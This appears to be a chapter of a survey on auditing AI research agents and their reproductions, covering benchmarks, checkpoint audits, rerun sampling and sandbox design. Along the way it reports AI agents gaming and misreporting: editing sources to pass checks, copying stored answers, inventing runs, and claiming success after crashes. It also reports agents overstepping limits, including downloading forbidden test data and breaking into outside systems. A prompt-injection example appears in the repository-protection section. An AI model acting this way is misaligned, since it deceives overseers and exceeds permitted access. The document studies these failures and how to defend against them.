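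| Run too small to show the effect | 4 | Trained on little data, the image classifier ViT lost to older networks |
| Result saved under the wrong name | 2 | "acc" instead of "accuracy" |
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent tested BERT on one language task instead of the full set |

Seventeen of the 30 runs showed at least one pattern. Twelve had a problem with the method, protocol or scale, even without counting wrong names and incomplete experiments, which are easier to notice. The worst report concerned PPO, a method for training agents by trial and error. All nine runs on simulated robots crashed, but the report claimed success at continuous control based on a simpler game with discrete moves.

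An auditor that scales down an expensive experiment to fit its budget can wrongly fault a sound paper. ViT, for example, needs pretraining on a great deal of data, so a small run can work correctly and still support the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Repeating that run would support the same wrong conclusion.

The evidence for components replaced by lookups is weaker. According to the main text, an agent reproducing RAG, in which a model retrieves documents before it answers, replaced the answering model with a search for exact text matches and reached the target score without any training. In the appendix's account of the same run, the model answered from memory when retrieval failed, and scored 1.8% instead of 42.1%. None of the appendix's case descriptions mentions a lookup. The program with two hard-coded examples in AgentSWE shows that the risk is still real.

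### What ABE-Ralph runs and what it reads

The agent runs the experiment, but the separate verifier only reads three files: the saved scores, the report and the main script. Yu and colleagues describe its checks more ambitiously in the main text than in the algorithms they print in the appendix:

| Check | Main text | Printed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The method beats the baseline as in the paper, within a tolerance | The score file contains an entry for each dataset and for the method |
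| Logic | Compares the contract, logs and results | A language model reads the paper's claims and the agent's report |
| Code | Compares the structure of the program with the reference method | Searches the main script for the names of required components |

The difference matters for undisclosed changes. If the agent cut the training data and the report doesn't mention it, the language model has no evidence of the change. A required component that exists in name but does nothing could pass the search for names. The printed DPR contract lists no required components, so the code check would have nothing to look for. The printed algorithm's final verdict also ignores the number check's result, apart from whether the score file exists. The released program may do more than the printed algorithms.

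Nobody independently labelled the 30 runs, so the study gives neither recall nor precision, and a "clean" run is one that passed ABE-Ralph's own checks. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 on the researchers' overall measure, against 51.0 for Claude Code with equivalent instructions, but that measure rewards tidy, complete and crash-free reproductions, not the detection of flaws. An ablation has the same limitation. Removing the instructions for checking logic lowered the average score by 5.5 points, from 44.2, while removing those for code lowered it by 1.6 and those for numbers by 0.7. These drops show how the instructions affected the agent's work, but they are weak evidence of which check finds more errors.

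### A declared property or a reference method

ARATest needs a claim precise enough to declare and results to test it on, but it doesn't need a description of how the method works. ABE-Ralph needs a trusted description of the method, its data and its expected scores, which exists for DPR or ViT. An AI-written paper about a new method has no such reference except its own method section. An auditor could write a contract from that section and check the code against it, much as ReAgent does, but this check would miss any mistake in the method itself. For example, code that chooses features before splitting the data would pass if the contract describes the steps in that order.

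Each approach also misses mistakes that the other could catch. In the repository where the gain was credited to a propensity score the code never used, the stated percentage matches the reported errors. A property that checks the arithmetic would hold, so only comparing the code with the described method exposes the problem. In the APT paper, the stated speedup would be wrong even if the code implemented the method exactly as described.

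## DiscoveryAgent's audit agents: auditing from saved checkpoints

Most auditors start from the files that remain when a project ends. Those files may not show which experiments the research system tried first, or what the code looked like when it produced a particular number. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves this history as it works, and *audit agents* that can search the history and run new code from its saved checkpoints. In the two experiments that tested the audit agents, they only read and did not run new code.

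### What the system saves

DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, each of which tests one hypothesis that either the system or a scientist chooses. A language model called the director then sends instructions, called *queries*, one at a time to other agents, such as one that writes and runs code or one that searches the web. The agent answers each query with a written report. One project on classifying stars took four rounds and 38 queries.

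For every query, the system saves a *checkpoint*, a file containing the director's conversation, the results so far, the running report and the settings, along with a human-readable version. For every round, it also saves the log, the starting settings, and the report before and after the system merges it into its long-term memory. These files form the checkpoint tree. Separately, the version-control program Git stores each version of the code, data and figures, labelled with its round and query. An auditor can therefore compare the agents' reasoning at any step with the files that existed at that step.

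If the system behind the blood-sample paper had kept such a record, the checkpoints would show any earlier runs with other seeds, and the Git history would show when somebody typed 0.93 into the plotting script.

The record isn't fully reliable, because the agent that runs the code returns only a short summary of what it did. If the summary is wrong, the query report will be wrong too, so an auditor has to check the report against the code and output from the same step. The method also needs a system that saves its history from the start, so it doesn't help with a paper whose authors kept only the final files.

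*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) requires this kind of record. It defines a research agent as auditable only if reviewers can verify the agent's claims with far less effort than the research took, using the agent's outputs, a structured record of where each claim came from, and the cited sources. A system fails if reviewers have to rerun experiments or piece together its reasoning from logs. This is a sensible design goal, since a rerun can take as many resources as the original experiment. But a method can be well recorded and still be wrong. The checkpoints for the blood-sample paper would accurately record that the code chose its features before splitting the data, and the 88.0% would still be too high.

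### One configuration for reading and one for running

An audit agent is a coding agent with access to the checkpoints, the system's memory files and the Git history. It comes in two configurations.

The read-only configuration can open and search files and use shell commands, but it can't write, edit or fetch web pages. A scientist can ask it why the system ran an analysis, which code produced a figure, or what evidence supports a claim. Queen and colleagues state that such a session can't alter or rerun the research, which makes it a static auditor. (The line isn't perfectly sharp, since an agent with a shell might still calculate a small result from saved numbers.)

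The execution-enabled configuration can also write and run scripts. It has read-only access to the checkpoints and the research code, and puts new scripts in a separate folder. In MechEvalAgent, the auditor sometimes edited the source files to make an item pass, which read-only access prevents. The auditor could still write a new script that departs from the original method, but a reviewer could see the change in the script.

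Queen and colleagues used this second configuration in two of their case studies, one on genes and one on home insurance. In the gene study, DiscoveryAgent reported that "relay genes", which many genes regulate and which affect many others, are often linked to autoimmune disease. The original analysis gave an odds ratio of 2.91, meaning that the odds of a link were 2.91 times as high for relay genes as for other genes. The audit agents got 2.44, which is 16% lower, using a fixed list of disease genes and a later definition of a relay gene. The finding still holds in a somewhat weaker form, and because the definitions had changed, the mismatch doesn't show that the first number was wrong.

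A second reproduction in the same study changed a conclusion. DiscoveryAgent had found that relay genes are unusually likely to be possible drug targets, but it had used several definitions of a drug target and ignored that some genes have been studied much more than others. When the audit agents used one definition and adjusted for how much is known about each gene, only the association with small-molecule drugs held up. A careful reader could have raised these objections, but finding out how much they mattered required running the analysis.

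In the insurance study, DiscoveryAgent found that the median home-insurance premium in Florida rose 57% between 2018 and 2023, from $1,400 to $2,200. As a follow-up, the audit agents extended the comparison back to 2013, when the median was $1,200, and found a rise of 83%. The paper's abstract reports the 83% figure, so a headline result comes from the audit rather than the research run. New findings from an auditor also need to be checked.

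### Fifty claims, half of them altered

The automated benchmark measures how well an auditor can spot false claims when it has the research record, or *trace*. The research task was to sort variable stars into seven types by how their brightness changes. Three systems had attempted it: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (an AI scientist system), and a general coding agent that the researchers repeatedly prompted to continue.

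Queen and colleagues extracted 50 claims from each system's final report. They then made five test cases per system, each with a different random selection of 25 altered claims. There were eight kinds of alteration:

- changing a number
- changing a sample size
- inflating an effect
- misstating statistical significance
- giving a result a stronger interpretation
- misdescribing the method
- misdescribing the validation
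- deleting a stated limitation

Claude models made the alterations, and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) audited the claims in the Codex software. The auditor labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a detection, and ordinary code compared the labels with the list of altered claims.

On DiscoveryAgent's trace, Sol reached an F1 of 96.5%, and Terra and Luna came close. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and raised one false alarm would score 96%. All three scored lower on the traces of Kosmos and the coding agent, where Terra's and Luna's scores fell more than Sol's.

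As a control, the auditors checked the same reports without any trace. Sol's average F1 fell to 26.8% for DiscoveryAgent's report, 13.5% for Kosmos's and 31.5% for the coding agent's. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 66.7%, so Sol must have missed most of the altered claims. If at least half of its flags on DiscoveryAgent's report were correct, it found about four or five of the 25. This also suggests that the altered claims were hard to recognize from their wording alone.

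### What the benchmark compares

The auditors had read-only access and no network connection in every condition, so the benchmark doesn't show whether auditors find more flaws by running code. It does add to the evidence from Luo and colleagues that logs and code help an auditor that only reads them.

The same models audited traces from all three systems and found errors more easily in DiscoveryAgent's, so the comparison is between the traces, not the auditors. The paper's abstract states that audit agents "identify errors at higher rates than previous AI scientist agents", which could be misread to mean that the other systems did the auditing and did it worse.

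Sol's misses show why. One altered claim in Kosmos's report gave the share of stars with data in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the true value was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. Another altered claim lowered the confusion rate between two rare types of star from 43% to 34%, and five of nine audits caught it. The correct value was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table.

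The coding agent had left a single working folder of logs, scripts and results. One alteration to its report deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose and evaluate the model. All three audits missed the deletion because the evidence was spread over several experiments. Two of nine audits missed an inflated score for a rare star type because several summaries mixed numbers from different versions of the model.

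A well-organised record plausibly helped, but the traces also differ in content, and there was only one research run per system. The five test cases show how much the score depends on which claims the researchers altered, but not how much it would vary if DiscoveryAgent repeated the project. The alterations also weren't equally hard to detect. Language models rated the difficulty of each alteration without knowing which system the claim came from, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage in recall remained among alterations with the same rating.

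### Eight reviewers and one hour

The second experiment tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. Queen and colleagues took a DiscoveryAgent project on proteins after five rounds and had audit agents write it up as an academic paper. Language models then proposed 75 errors that would misrepresent the code or the logs. The researchers removed duplicates, errors that were too easy to spot, and errors that nobody could realistically find in the time allowed. A language model inserted the remaining 36 into the paper.

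Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly split into two groups of four, each had one self-timed hour to review it. The code group had the paper and the code, and could search for keywords but not use chatbots, coding agents or AI-enabled editors. The audit group had the paper, the code, the checkpoints and a read-only audit agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not told which group each reviewer was in, then matched the reviewers' findings to the 36 inserted errors. It gave the same answer in all five attempts for 53 of the 54 findings, and the two doubtful cases were settled by hand.

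| | Code group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that match an inserted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different inserted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Both of the paper's headline ratios come from this table. "Nine times" is the ratio between the shares of findings that matched an inserted error, 42.4% and 4.8%. "14x" is the ratio between the average numbers of inserted errors each reviewer found, 3.50 and 0.25. The four reviewers in the code group made only one match in total, and one more would have reduced the ratios to about 4.5 and 7. The advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

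The audit group still missed most of the errors. Its members found an average of 3.5 out of 36 each, a recall of about 10%. An hour is short for this work, since the human experts in the MechEvalAgent study averaged 2.2 hours per project. The abstract describes the matches as "valid errors", but reviewers got no credit for finding real flaws that nobody had inserted, so some of the 39 unmatched findings may be correct.

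The ban on AI tools matters most for interpreting the gap, because it left the audit group with two advantages over the code group, an AI assistant and the checkpoints, and the study can't separate their effects. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding agent would have shown what the checkpoints add, and it might have done nearly as well as the audit group. Some of the inserted errors may also have been detectable only from the agents' logs, which the code group didn't have. The experiment therefore compares AI-assisted review with manual review. It doesn't test whether running the code helps reviewers, because the audit interface was read-only.

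In one session, the audit agent flagged a statistical inconsistency, and the reviewer disagreed, pointing to a figure. The agent then worked out that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the objection. Such exchanges are a good way to remove false alarms, though a confident reviewer who is wrong might also persuade an auditor to withdraw a correct flag.

### The download of test data

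An audit agent also found a serious problem in DiscoveryAgent's own work. The protein project used ProteinGym, a public benchmark for predicting how a mutation changes what a protein does. The researchers had held back 140,810 mutations for the final test and told the system not to obtain the test data, but it downloaded some of it in a run without human steering.

The audit agent noticed that the system was using stored predictions, traced them to the download and identified the round when this happened. Rerunning the code would probably not have exposed this, because the stored file would still have been there and produced the same score.

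Queen and colleagues restarted the project at Round 6 from the checkpoint saved at the end of Round 5, which implies that the download happened after Round 5. Before restarting, they blocked known web addresses for ProteinGym results and isolated the system's files more strictly. Later audits found no further access to the test data in the restarted run or in a separate run steered by a scientist.

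Saved checkpoints let the team keep five rounds of work. Kosmos had also retrieved ProteinGym labels and scores from the internet, and the researchers dropped it from that comparison. Blocking a list of known addresses doesn't block copies of the data hosted elsewhere. The later finding of no violations also depends on audit agents, and nobody has measured how often they miss this kind of violation.

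### Inserted errors and natural ones

Researchers can measure an auditor's recall by inserting errors, which was not possible with FabScore's human check. It is unclear whether an auditor that finds inserted errors will also find the errors that research systems make on their own.

In the automated benchmark, the researchers altered the claims after the project had ended and left the trace unchanged, so every altered claim contradicted an accurate record or at least lacked support in it. Natural errors often occur during the research itself, and then the code, checkpoints and report can all be consistent with one another.

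In Round 3 of the gene study, for example, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify *paralogs*, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. But "CD" labels cell-surface molecules, many of them unrelated. An audit found the mistake, which undermined the round's conclusion. A search for contradictions between the report and the record would have found nothing, because the report described what the system had done, so the auditor or the scientist had to know some biology to catch the mistake.

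Inserted numbers may also be easier to catch than natural mistakes. If a researcher changes 44.3% to 58.7%, the new value probably appears nowhere in the files, unlike the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. Deleted limitations are harder to catch because the auditor has to notice what is missing.

Half of the claims are false, which is also artificial. An auditor that finds 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones would have about the same F1 as Sol here, but its precision would be only 56% if one claim in 20 were false. Some of the supposedly sound claims may also contain natural errors, as some of Dong's "clean" packages did.

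The natural errors that the audit agents found in the case studies are better evidence that the agents can be useful, but there are only a handful. The agents found the downloaded test data and the false gene families by reading alone, while checking the drug-target claim required a new analysis. Nobody independently listed every error in these projects, so it is unknown how many the agents missed.

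## Getting research code to run: environments, compute and isolation

DiscoveryAgent's audit agents started from checkpoints that the research system had saved while it worked. An auditor that receives an ordinary repository has to build a working environment itself, and many attempts fail at this step. The authors may not have recorded which library versions they used, a newer version may break the code, and an older one may not work on new hardware. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) looked at 28 machine-learning papers with code and data that independent researchers had tried to reproduce in a 2022 challenge. The researchers fully reproduced only 18, and six of the other ten attempts failed even after they talked to the authors.

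### CORE-Bench: can an agent run the delivered code?

Siegel and colleagues took 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine, with code in Python or R. The code came from CodeOcean, a site that stores research code together with a working environment. For each paper, they wrote questions that an agent can answer only from the code's output, such as a model's test accuracy after its tenth round of training. To succeed on a paper, the agent has to answer every question correctly. To allow for noise, the researchers ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval.

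Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty, which makes 270 tasks. At the middle level, the agent gets a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building a *container*. A container is a packaged environment with the right software already installed. The scores are for CORE-Agent running on GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024.

| Level | What the agent gets | Score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | 60.0% |
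| Medium | The code, instructions and a Dockerfile | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code and a README file | 21.5% |

The agent's score fell by about two points when it had to run a prepared container, and by another 36 when it had to build the environment. Agents often tried repeatedly to install the same library until they reached the limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 on the papers used for development increased the score only from 26% to 31%. Successful attempts cost an average of $0.54 and failed ones $2.59.

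These scores are now out of date. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on the hard level in Claude Code, compared with 42% in CORE-Agent. The benchmark's team checked the failures by hand and found eight tasks where the grading had rejected valid answers. In some of them, the three original runs had given identical results, so the prediction interval had zero width and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. The team also removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. After these changes, the score rose to 95%.

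*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a more thorough correction, based on reading the logs of strong agents. It found errors in 15 tasks. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, the agent could take the answer from a file already in the repository. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected set, and several other agents missed one. Two agents solved all of a further 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

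The choice of *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, still matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks in Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, even though CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task and Codex had 45 minutes. Of 56 failures sorted by cause, 18 came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity, 14 from running out of time on repeated repairs, and six from being unable to install a dependency. One agent calculated four AUC values correctly but reported the wrong one. An auditor that makes this kind of mistake could wrongly fault a sound paper.

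Small repairs worked better than rewriting. Agents solved the task 95.2% of the time when they fixed the cause of a crash, but only 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. In one task, the data loader crashed because the path to the workspace exceeded a system limit of 108 bytes. Several agents set the number of parallel loading processes to zero, and the original experiment then ran. A repair like this doesn't affect the result, but an auditor that rewrites the experiment is no longer testing the delivered code.

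Near-perfect scores don't show that these agents are good auditors. Every paper in the benchmark was known to be reproducible, a selection bias that *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also points out. The benchmark grades answers against the code's output, not the number in the paper, so it doesn't test whether an agent would notice a false claim. The original selection also excluded code that took more than 45 minutes to run or needed more than a simple command. Even an agent that can install anything can't replace a missing checkpoint, which was a common reason for excluding repositories from the ReAgent study.

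Agents save people time on this work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a randomized study in which five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, half of the time with Codex and half without any AI tools. Manual sessions took 2.11 times as long as sessions with Codex. Codex finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help beyond the initial setup, and it at least partly overcame all but two of the 114 obstacles it met. The participants had co-written the paper and knew when they were using an agent, and nobody checked whether the reproduced results were correct, so the study is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

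### REPRO-Bench: can an agent judge the result?

*REPRO-Bench* adds the verdict. The agent gets a social science paper, its code and data, and a list of its main findings, and gives the paper a score:

- 1: the main findings don't reproduce.
- 2: the code has small errors that leave the findings intact.
- 3: only the reporting has errors, such as wrong rounding.
- 4: everything reproduces.

The correct scores for the 112 papers come from published reproduction reports, mostly by social scientists. The average package has 142 files and takes up 4.2 GB. Most of the code is in Stata, a commercial statistics program.

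The best existing agent, again CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, chose the correct score for 21.4% of the papers, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers then built REPRO-Agent by adding instructions about common mistakes, which raised accuracy to 36.6%. But 48 of the 112 papers have a score of 4, so always answering "4" would have been correct for 42.9%.

REPRO-Agent's improvement came from answering more often. CORE-Agent gave a valid score for 52 papers and was right about 24 of them, or 46%. REPRO-Agent gave a valid score for 104 and was right about 41, or 39%. One of its added instructions was to write down a dummy score first and refine it later, which guarantees an answer even when the agent learns nothing. This is reasonable for earning points on the benchmark, but a real auditor who learns nothing about a claim should report it as blocked.

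Many of the wrong verdicts came from agents treating blocked runs as failed reproductions. Stata saves its error messages in a log file, so some agents saw an empty screen and concluded that the results didn't match. More often, the agents couldn't find data in another folder of the same package. When agents wrongly rated an irreproducible paper as fully reproducible, they had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42% of cases.

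The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do much better. *PaperRepro* (2026), a system tested on the same papers, separately measures whether it can run the package and get usable output, so readers can see how many wrong verdicts come from broken installations.

### Missing seeds and traces

Even if the code installs, the auditor may not be able to repeat the original run. Ding and colleagues found that 20 of 24 AI research systems release code, but only nine (38%) release seeds or execution traces. These counts are among the survey's firmer results, because its two readers agreed more often about released files than about matters such as how autonomous a system is.

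Without the seed, the auditor has to measure the noise with several runs. While choosing papers for CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ran a program that printed a "spike probability" of 0.42 the first time and 0.78 the second, so a single run could not confirm or refute a reported value. Even three runs may not be enough. For one CORE-Bench task, the first three runs gave the same answer, but two more showed that it varied.

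A recorded seed may also reproduce a result only if the auditor runs the whole program. In another task, the script sets its seed at the beginning, and a later step draws random samples to calculate a p-value. Running only the later step skips the seed, so the samples differ each time. An auditor that reruns only that step to save time could therefore find a mismatch that it caused.

### How much to rerun

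Suppose the table in a paper has 40 cells, each from its own experiment of three hours on a graphics card. The auditor has three options:

| Option | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun of all 40 experiments, 120 hours | Whether the code produces each reported number | Whether the numbers mean what the paper claims |
| Reduced rerun, with less data or shorter training | Whether the code installs, runs to the end and responds to its inputs | Whether the reported numbers are right |
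| Full rerun of 8 random cells, 24 hours | Whether those 8 numbers are right, and a limit on how many others could be wrong | Which of the other 32 are wrong |

A reduced rerun is a good first step because it finds blocked claims with little compute. It can also expose a result that was typed in rather than computed, since a model trained for one hundredth of the normal time shouldn't reach exactly the published accuracy. But a reduced rerun is a different experiment, and it can make a sound method look faulty, as the small ViT run under ABE-Ralph did.

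Shrinking the test set also hides errors. In the blood-sample example, the reported 84.5% differs from the real 81.0% by 3.5 points. If the auditor tests the classifier on a random 20 of the 200 patients, the score has a standard error of about eight points, which is too large to distinguish the two values. Scoring all 200 patients with a saved checkpoint would be precise and take little compute, but it would leave the training untested.

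The third option keeps each experiment at full size and runs fewer of them. If *m* of the *n* cells are wrong and the auditor picks *k* at random, there are C(*n*, *k*) possible samples, of which C(*n* − *m*, *k*) contain no wrong cell. The chance of picking at least one wrong cell is therefore

*P* = 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With 40 cells, 4 of them wrong, and 4 reruns, the chance that every chosen cell is sound is 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37, or about 64%. The auditor therefore finds at least one wrong cell 36% of the time. Other cases follow from the same formula:

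| Cells rerun, out of 40 | 1 wrong cell | 4 wrong cells | 10 wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| 8 | 20% | 61% | 92% |
| 17 | 43% | 90% | 99.9% |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread errors. If eight random cells all reproduce, the auditor can rule out 12 or more wrong cells with 95% confidence, but not 11. However, it would probably miss a single false number in the most important cell, so the auditor should always rerun the headline result and sample from the rest.

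The formula assumes a rerun always exposes a wrong cell. If noise or a loose tolerance lowers that rate to 80%, the chance of catching an error with eight reruns falls from 61% to 51%. The auditor must also choose the cells itself, after the authors have delivered the paper. Otherwise, the authors could make sure those cells are right.

Wrong cells often share a cause, as FabScore's clustered flags showed, so an auditor can find more faults by checking cells that are unlikely to share one. Suppose a table has ten rows of four cells, and a faulty script produced one whole row. Checking eight random cells finds the fault 61% of the time, while checking one cell in each of eight rows finds it 80% of the time.

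### Published hardware, time limits and costs

Most of the evidence on agents that run research code comes from small experiments on modest machines:

| Study | Hardware | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, 2024 | Standard cloud machines, some with a T4 graphics card | 2 hours per task |
| Corrected CORE-Bench, 2026 | Similar machines | 45 minutes per task, or 5 hours in CORE-Agent |
| Randomized study with people, 2026 | A40 graphics card with 48 GB of memory for machine-learning papers | 3 hours per session |

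A time limit can make an audit fail even when its analysis is correct. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, fixed the path problem described above and calculated the right AUC, but reached its 45-minute limit before delivering the answer.

Model fees are low for experiments of this size. CORE-Agent with GPT-4o cost an average of $2.96 per hard task in 2024. The Princeton leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists $87.16 for Opus 4.5's run on the hard level, or about $1.94 for each of 45 tasks. The older Opus 4.1 cost $331.79 and solved far fewer tasks. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard uses list prices, without discounts for repeated input. These figures don't include machine rental, which would be the larger cost for an experiment that trains a model for days.

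Running tasks in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total compute used. Siegel and colleagues estimated that their 270 tasks could take over 20 days if run one after another, but finished them in a little over two hours on hundreds of machines.

Tight limits also encourage the undisclosed simplifications that ABE-Ralph looks for. *Audit-Grade Harness for Agent-driven Scientific Computation Workflows* calls these *silent degradation*. Its harness, the software around the agent, rents cloud computers so that simulations can run at the size used in the original paper. In one case study, it repeated a simulation of air and heat in a data centre at the published resolution. The three case studies demonstrate the design, but they don't measure how many flaws it would catch.

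### Protecting the host from the audited code

The auditor runs code that nobody has vetted, and even installing a package can execute code from its author. A *sandbox* limits the damage this code can do, and some kinds of sandbox protect better than others.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system and a limited share of memory and processing time. It shares the host computer's *kernel*, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape from the container. A user-space kernel such as gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of the program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine isolates the program more strongly by running a complete operating system with its own kernel. A microVM such as Firecracker is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Siegel and colleagues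 ran each CORE-Bench task in a separate virtual machine and deleted the machine afterwards.

Isolation is only useful if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing or destroying. An auditor doesn't need passwords, cloud credentials or the only copy of a dataset. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its backups. The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, and a warning in its prompt doesn't restrict that access.

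### Protecting the evidence from the auditor

A *read-only mount* would have stopped MechEvalAgent from editing source files, because the operating system refuses all writes to the folder. The auditor can make small repairs in a copy and save each change as a patch.

Each test should also start in a fresh workspace. Suppose the auditor shuffles the labels in the blood-sample data to look for leakage and saves the result over its working copy. If it then reruns the experiment on the new training objective in the same folder, the accuracy falls to around 50%, and the auditor reports a mismatch that it caused. A similar problem occurred in the corrected CORE-Bench, where links in one task pointed to the folder of a different run, so the data folder looked empty. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed and repaired the links, but GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent did not.

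Jarmak adds a rule that nobody can change the verdict on a tested version, and that a repaired version gets a new identity and a new test.

### Keeping stored answers and planted instructions from the auditor

After GPT-5.4 found the empty data folder, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted an AUC from the wrong experiment. An auditor that finds and submits the right number this way will confirm a claim without testing it. An agent can also find the answer in the repository, as in the 20 CORE-Bench tasks with answers in existing files. In 2024, one agent tried to create a CodeOcean account to look up a paper's software requirements, and Siegel and colleagues then blocked the site.

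Seeing the reported value can affect an honest calculation too. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models the same problems with and without four possible answers. Accuracy, corrected for guessing, was 20 to 39 points higher when the models could see the options. In many cases, a model calculated the same wrong value both times but, when shown the options, chose the closest one. An auditor that knows the paper reports 88.0% might treat its own 86.4% as close enough. This is another reason to withhold the report from the agent that runs the code, as MechEvalAgent does, and to let an ordinary program compare the results.

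The auditor should therefore run the code in a copy of the repository without saved results, notebook output or cached predictions. Some files are hard to classify, because a saved model may be the output of one experiment and the input of the next. Reading the deleted logs is also valuable for the audit, so a second agent can inspect the complete repository while the first runs the stripped copy.

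A repository can also contain text that influences an AI auditor. A language model receives its instructions and the files it reads in the same stream of text, so it can mistake file contents for instructions, which is called *prompt injection*. For example, a comment in a script might state that a human has already verified the results and that AI reviewers should skip them. Text written without malice can also mislead the auditor. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code look for instruction files named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` in a project, and an AI research system may have left one behind with advice such as "use the small dataset to save time".

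The auditor should take its instructions only from files outside the repository. Its tools can also reject any verdict submitted without the command and output that support it. No filter catches every instruction planted in the repository, so the sandbox has to limit what the auditor can do if it follows one.

### Protecting outside systems from the auditor

An agent with unrestricted internet access can send data, create accounts or attack other computers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents being tested had broken into real organisations' systems.

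A *network allow-list* blocks all connections except those to named sites, such as an official package archive and the host of a dataset. It is stricter than a list of forbidden sites, such as the one Queen and colleagues used for ProteinGym. A program outside the sandbox has to enforce it, because an agent with full control of the sandbox could change rules stored inside. Even an allowed site can cause problems if it accepts uploads or delivers a malicious package. The auditor can therefore download everything and disconnect the sandbox before running the research code.

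An allow-list prevents some code from running. The agents that solved nearly every corrected CORE-Bench task had full web access, so their scores don't show how well they would do behind an allow-list. If a repository needs a site that isn't on the list, the auditor should report the claim as blocked and name the site, so a person can decide whether to allow it.

### Zero2Repo's two phases

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these protections. The benchmark gives coding agents a description of a program and an empty folder, then checks the finished program with hidden tests. It doesn't test auditors, but an audit also needs to separate the agent's work from the run that decides the verdict.

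1. In the *solve* phase, the agent works in a container that has the necessary tools but not the tests. Code-hosting sites are blocked, and the package installer refuses to install the original program.
2. The agent submits its work by writing a marker file. A scan then rejects any program that imports the original.
3. For the *judge* phase, the system copies the agent's folder into a fresh container without a network connection. It leaves behind any packages or settings that the agent changed elsewhere in the first container.
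4. The system adds the hidden tests and runs them. The agent never sees the output.

Each phase has a two-hour limit. The program fails in the second container if it depends on anything the agent installed outside its folder.

An auditor could work the same way. In the first phase, it would install the blood-sample code, correct the old file name and write a script that shuffles the labels. In the second phase, a separate program would copy the original repository, the patch and the script into a clean container, disconnect the network and run everything. The auditor would have to save its installation steps as a recipe, because its environment would disappear. Anyone could then repeat the audit from the recipe and the patch.

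Unlike an auditor, Yang and colleagues knew what correct programs should do and had checked their tests against working and deliberately broken versions. An auditor writes its own tests, so it needs a similar check. For the shuffled-label test, it could first run its script on a small dataset with a known leak and confirm that the score stays high after shuffling.

The results also show why the record should separate the causes of failure. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and software on 17 tasks, and 172 of the 306 runs failed. In 121 of those, the program failed at least one test. The other 51 never produced a complete test result. Both kinds of failure score zero, although the logs show which occurred. In an audit, most of the 51 would be blocked claims, and counting them as flaws would exaggerate the number of bad papers.

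### Proof that a run took place

The auditor may report a run that never happened. Ran and colleagues re-examined an earlier atmospheric science benchmark and found recorded solutions that described running code when none appeared to have run. The original graders had counted these as ordinary calculation errors. In another benchmark, GPT-4o claimed to have worked out a mathematical expansion and collected the error terms, but it had reached its answer by a rule of thumb.

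Ran and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 436 problems in which the model must write a program, and the computer runs it and records the answer. They report that invented runs were rare and occurred only with smaller models. That is reassuring about strong models, but the problems were short textbook calculations. An auditor under time pressure, with software that won't install, has more reason to skip a run. Even a low rate of invented runs matters, because they look the same as real ones in the auditor's report.

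The software around the auditor should therefore keep the log somewhere the auditor can't write. For each command, it can record the exact text, start and end times, complete output, exit code (a number that shows whether the program ended normally) and a fingerprint of the files used. An ordinary program can then easily catch a report that claims five reruns when the log contains two. The audit-grade harness keeps a permanent log of this kind for every action. It also has a second model check the work without seeing the first model's conversation.

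An auditor's confidence cannot replace a log. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, five Codex agents solved 93% of their tasks on average but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating solved tasks from failed ones. It fell as the number of failed commands rose, although that number was unrelated to success.

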